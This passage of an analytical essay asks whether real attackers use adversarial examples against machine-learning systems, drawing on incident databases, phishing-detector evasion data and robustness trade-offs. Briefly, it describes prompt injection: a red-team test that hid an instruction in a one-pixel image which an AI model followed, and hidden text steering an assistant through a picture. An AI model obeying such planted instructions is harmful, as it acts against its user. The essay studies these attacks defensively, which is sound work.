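| Forge a watermark on a given photograph | Anyone who knows the photograph | Content-preserving, nearly indistinguishable | Call the photograph a fake without evidence |
| Add a false detail to a medical scan | Usually nobody | Non-suspicious | Edit the finished image |
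| Falsify another country's weather forecast | Forecasters, with statistical checks | Non-suspicious | None that is obvious |
| Change the words in cleaned-up speech | Other people who hear the recording | Content-preserving | Send a different recording |
| Hide an attack on a water plant | The alarm software and the operators | Non-suspicious | Replay old readings, with control of every sensor |
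| Steer an AI assistant with a picture | The user, or nobody if an agent browses alone | Non-suspicious or unconstrained | Hidden text |
| Protect an artwork from imitation | The artist and the public | Content-preserving, nearly indistinguishable | Keep the work offline |

The sender of the kitten picture has no original to compare it with, so the attacker can start from any picture that people like to share. A grainy photograph of a long-haired cat on a patterned carpet would hide a much larger perturbation than a clean photograph would. Experiments that start from standard test photographs and allow only tiny changes may underestimate what this attacker can do. But the freedom to choose the picture doesn't change the comparison with phishing unless it also makes the sender and receiver more likely to share a codec.

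For several aims, some attackers can't use the simpler method. Replaying old readings is reliable only if the attacker controls every sensor, and a hostile state can't edit its neighbour's forecast. Attackers who lack the simpler option have the best reasons to compute an adversarial example.

Protecting an artwork and forging a watermark on a given photograph come closest to the case that Gilmer's group could not find, because both start from a fixed picture. An illustrator has to perturb the painting they want to sell, even if another would hide the noise better. Somebody who wants to discredit a particular news photograph can't switch to another either, and people who remember the original might notice a clumsy alteration. Having a fixed picture rules out one of the two ways Gilmer's attackers usually avoid the need for subtlety.

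The other option, making a more visible change, is still partly available. Some artists in the Glaze survey accepted plainly visible changes, and viewers may blame the distortion from a forged watermark on compression, which has already degraded many copies of news photographs online. In both cases a smaller change is better but a visible one can be good enough, so neither case fully meets the condition that the attacker fails as soon as anyone can detect a difference.

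### What attackers do in practice

To find out whether attackers use these methods, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from the gradients that researchers use to compute them. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

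PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* probably describes the same study. It is a copy of a record in the ATLAS collection of attacks on AI, and it lists 25 pages with the company's name restyled, 23 with a blurred logo, 20 with cropping and 3 with part of the page masked. The changes got the pages past the model that compares pages visually, but other parts of the detector still caught them.

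A blurred logo meant to fool a detector is an adversarial example in the broad sense. So the study is evidence that attackers avoid computed perturbations, but not that they avoid attacking machine-learning models. In a newer and much larger case, attackers hid harmless text in more than a million phishing emails to get them past filters, including AI-based ones, according to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). They didn't need a copy of the filter or have to search for the smallest change that would fool it.

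Real systems also have more parts than the models in most experiments. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that need many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the end. An attacker with a perfect perturbation for that model would still have to get past the earlier layers.

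As Apruzzese's group acknowledges, this evidence can't prove that nobody computes perturbations. A successful attack that looks like an ordinary error may never appear in a database. For example, if somebody hid the manipulation of a water plant, engineers might blame a faulty pump. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to hide network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese's group rather than reporting a new search.

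Larger collections exist now, though they may not reveal much more. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the AI Incident Database at 1,366 incidents in March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 have a usable label. Of these, 6,297 come from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a collection of AI-related harms and controversies. The vulnerability databases contain technical notices about exploits and data leaks, while the other collection contains news about topics such as discrimination and deepfakes. A case in which a manipulated picture cost one family \$2,000 would probably not appear in either.

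*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS. Academics had carried out some of these attacks as research, without malice, occasionally against working products. In other cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

Companies that investigate break-ins have better evidence of what criminals do, and their recent reports describe simpler methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that in early 2026 attackers targeted the software around leading models and had made no breakthrough against the models' core security. For example, a criminal group planted code in several popular software projects, including some associated with LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models from different companies. The code steals passwords and access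 keys.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that security leaders often worried about complex theoretical risks while the real weaknesses were basic mistakes. One company wanted protection against model theft, although it had no model of its own and used another company's over the internet. In a test attack on a client's system, Mandiant's staff hid an instruction in an image displayed as a single pixel. The user couldn't see the image, but the AI model read the text and followed it. An attacker who can do this has little reason to spend hours computing an altered photograph.

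Microsoft's investigators traced 23% of intrusions to phishing in the year to June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Attackers who can still get in by sending a message don't need a harder method.

### Testing for the worst case

Defenders can't wait for a criminal to demonstrate every weakness. Researchers who look for the worst possible input may find a flaw while it is still easy to fix, which matters for an image standard that cameras and phones could use for decades. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows that such tests can find flaws in working products. Changing a few bytes of a file fooled a neural network that Gmail's malware detection partly relies on. In response to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, the paper suggests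 that they could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best.

This is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't settle how much a defender should give up to pass them. A robust model often makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If it loses 5 percentage points of accuracy there and gains 45 under attack, it is the better choice only when attacks make up more than

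$$\frac{5}{5 + 45} = 10\%$$

of the inputs, assuming that all errors do equal harm. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which the break-even point was 7.1%. A phishing filter may well face that many attacks, but a hospital scanner almost certainly doesn't. On the other hand, a single false scan can do far more harm than a single misfiled email, and some training methods for VAEs seem to improve robustness without reducing quality.

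A defence that passes a test with small perturbations may still give little protection against other changes. Gilmer's group examined the best defence at the time for handwritten digits, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, the defence failed every time. Drawing random lines across the digits also defeated it, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the model. A learned codec trained to resist faint noise could likewise fail on a picture that an attacker designed from scratch.

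Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on part of this. They argued that a model with more errors should be easier to attack. He replied that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. His view fits generative models well, because a fraudster would need only one picture that reliably decodes to a payment request, even if the codec reproduced nearly every other photograph correctly.

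### Falling costs

Attacks that need expertise today may not need it for long. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report (2026) lists the falling cost of sophisticated attacks among the main effects of AI. A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common trace, so computing a perturbation may be a smaller expense. AI agents that write software can take over much of the work of building such a tool, which could change the comparison.

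But AI makes phishing more profitable too. TechRadar's *The fake Rolex problem* cites researchers who calculated that AI can increase an attacker's phishing profits up to 50-fold. Lower costs favour the adversarial example only if they help it more than the alternatives. In the invented example, reducing the picture's cost to zero added \$50 to its profit, which had been \$1,440 lower than the alternative's.

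Better defences against simple attacks could matter more, because they could make an attack nobody uses now attractive without any improvement in the attack itself. If filters and warier recipients cut the success rate of phishing to a quarter of its current level, 1,000 messages would bring in \$490, less than the picture's \$550. The rise in phishing suggests that this has not happened yet.

### Research without an attacker

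Much of this research doesn't depend on an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the early work on small perturbations had no security aim, and that Goodfellow and others chose small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Researchers still use adversarial examples to study how networks work, as the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) indicates. (Superposition is a proposed way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons.) Others use them to study accidental errors, as most of the work on medical scans did.

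*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) proposes using adversarial attacks for socially useful purposes. It lists some of the same obstacles for criminals as Gilmer's group does, including the need to fool a whole system and not just one model. Artists who perturb their own pictures face some of these obstacles too, but they have a reason to use adversarial examples even if no criminal does.

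*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about Gilmer's paper, suggests less flattering reasons for the field's popularity: one short equation defines the problem, researchers need no knowledge of a particular industry, and the results are fun to read. These reasons may explain why so many papers chose small perturbations, but they don't make the papers' findings about the models wrong.

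These other aims justify the experiments, but they don't justify claiming that criminals will copy them. Researchers can study accidental errors in scans without naming anyone who would tamper with a scanner. But if they recommend a defence for security reasons, they have to name such an attacker, because a hospital that pays for a more robust network has less money left to encrypt its scans and sign its images.
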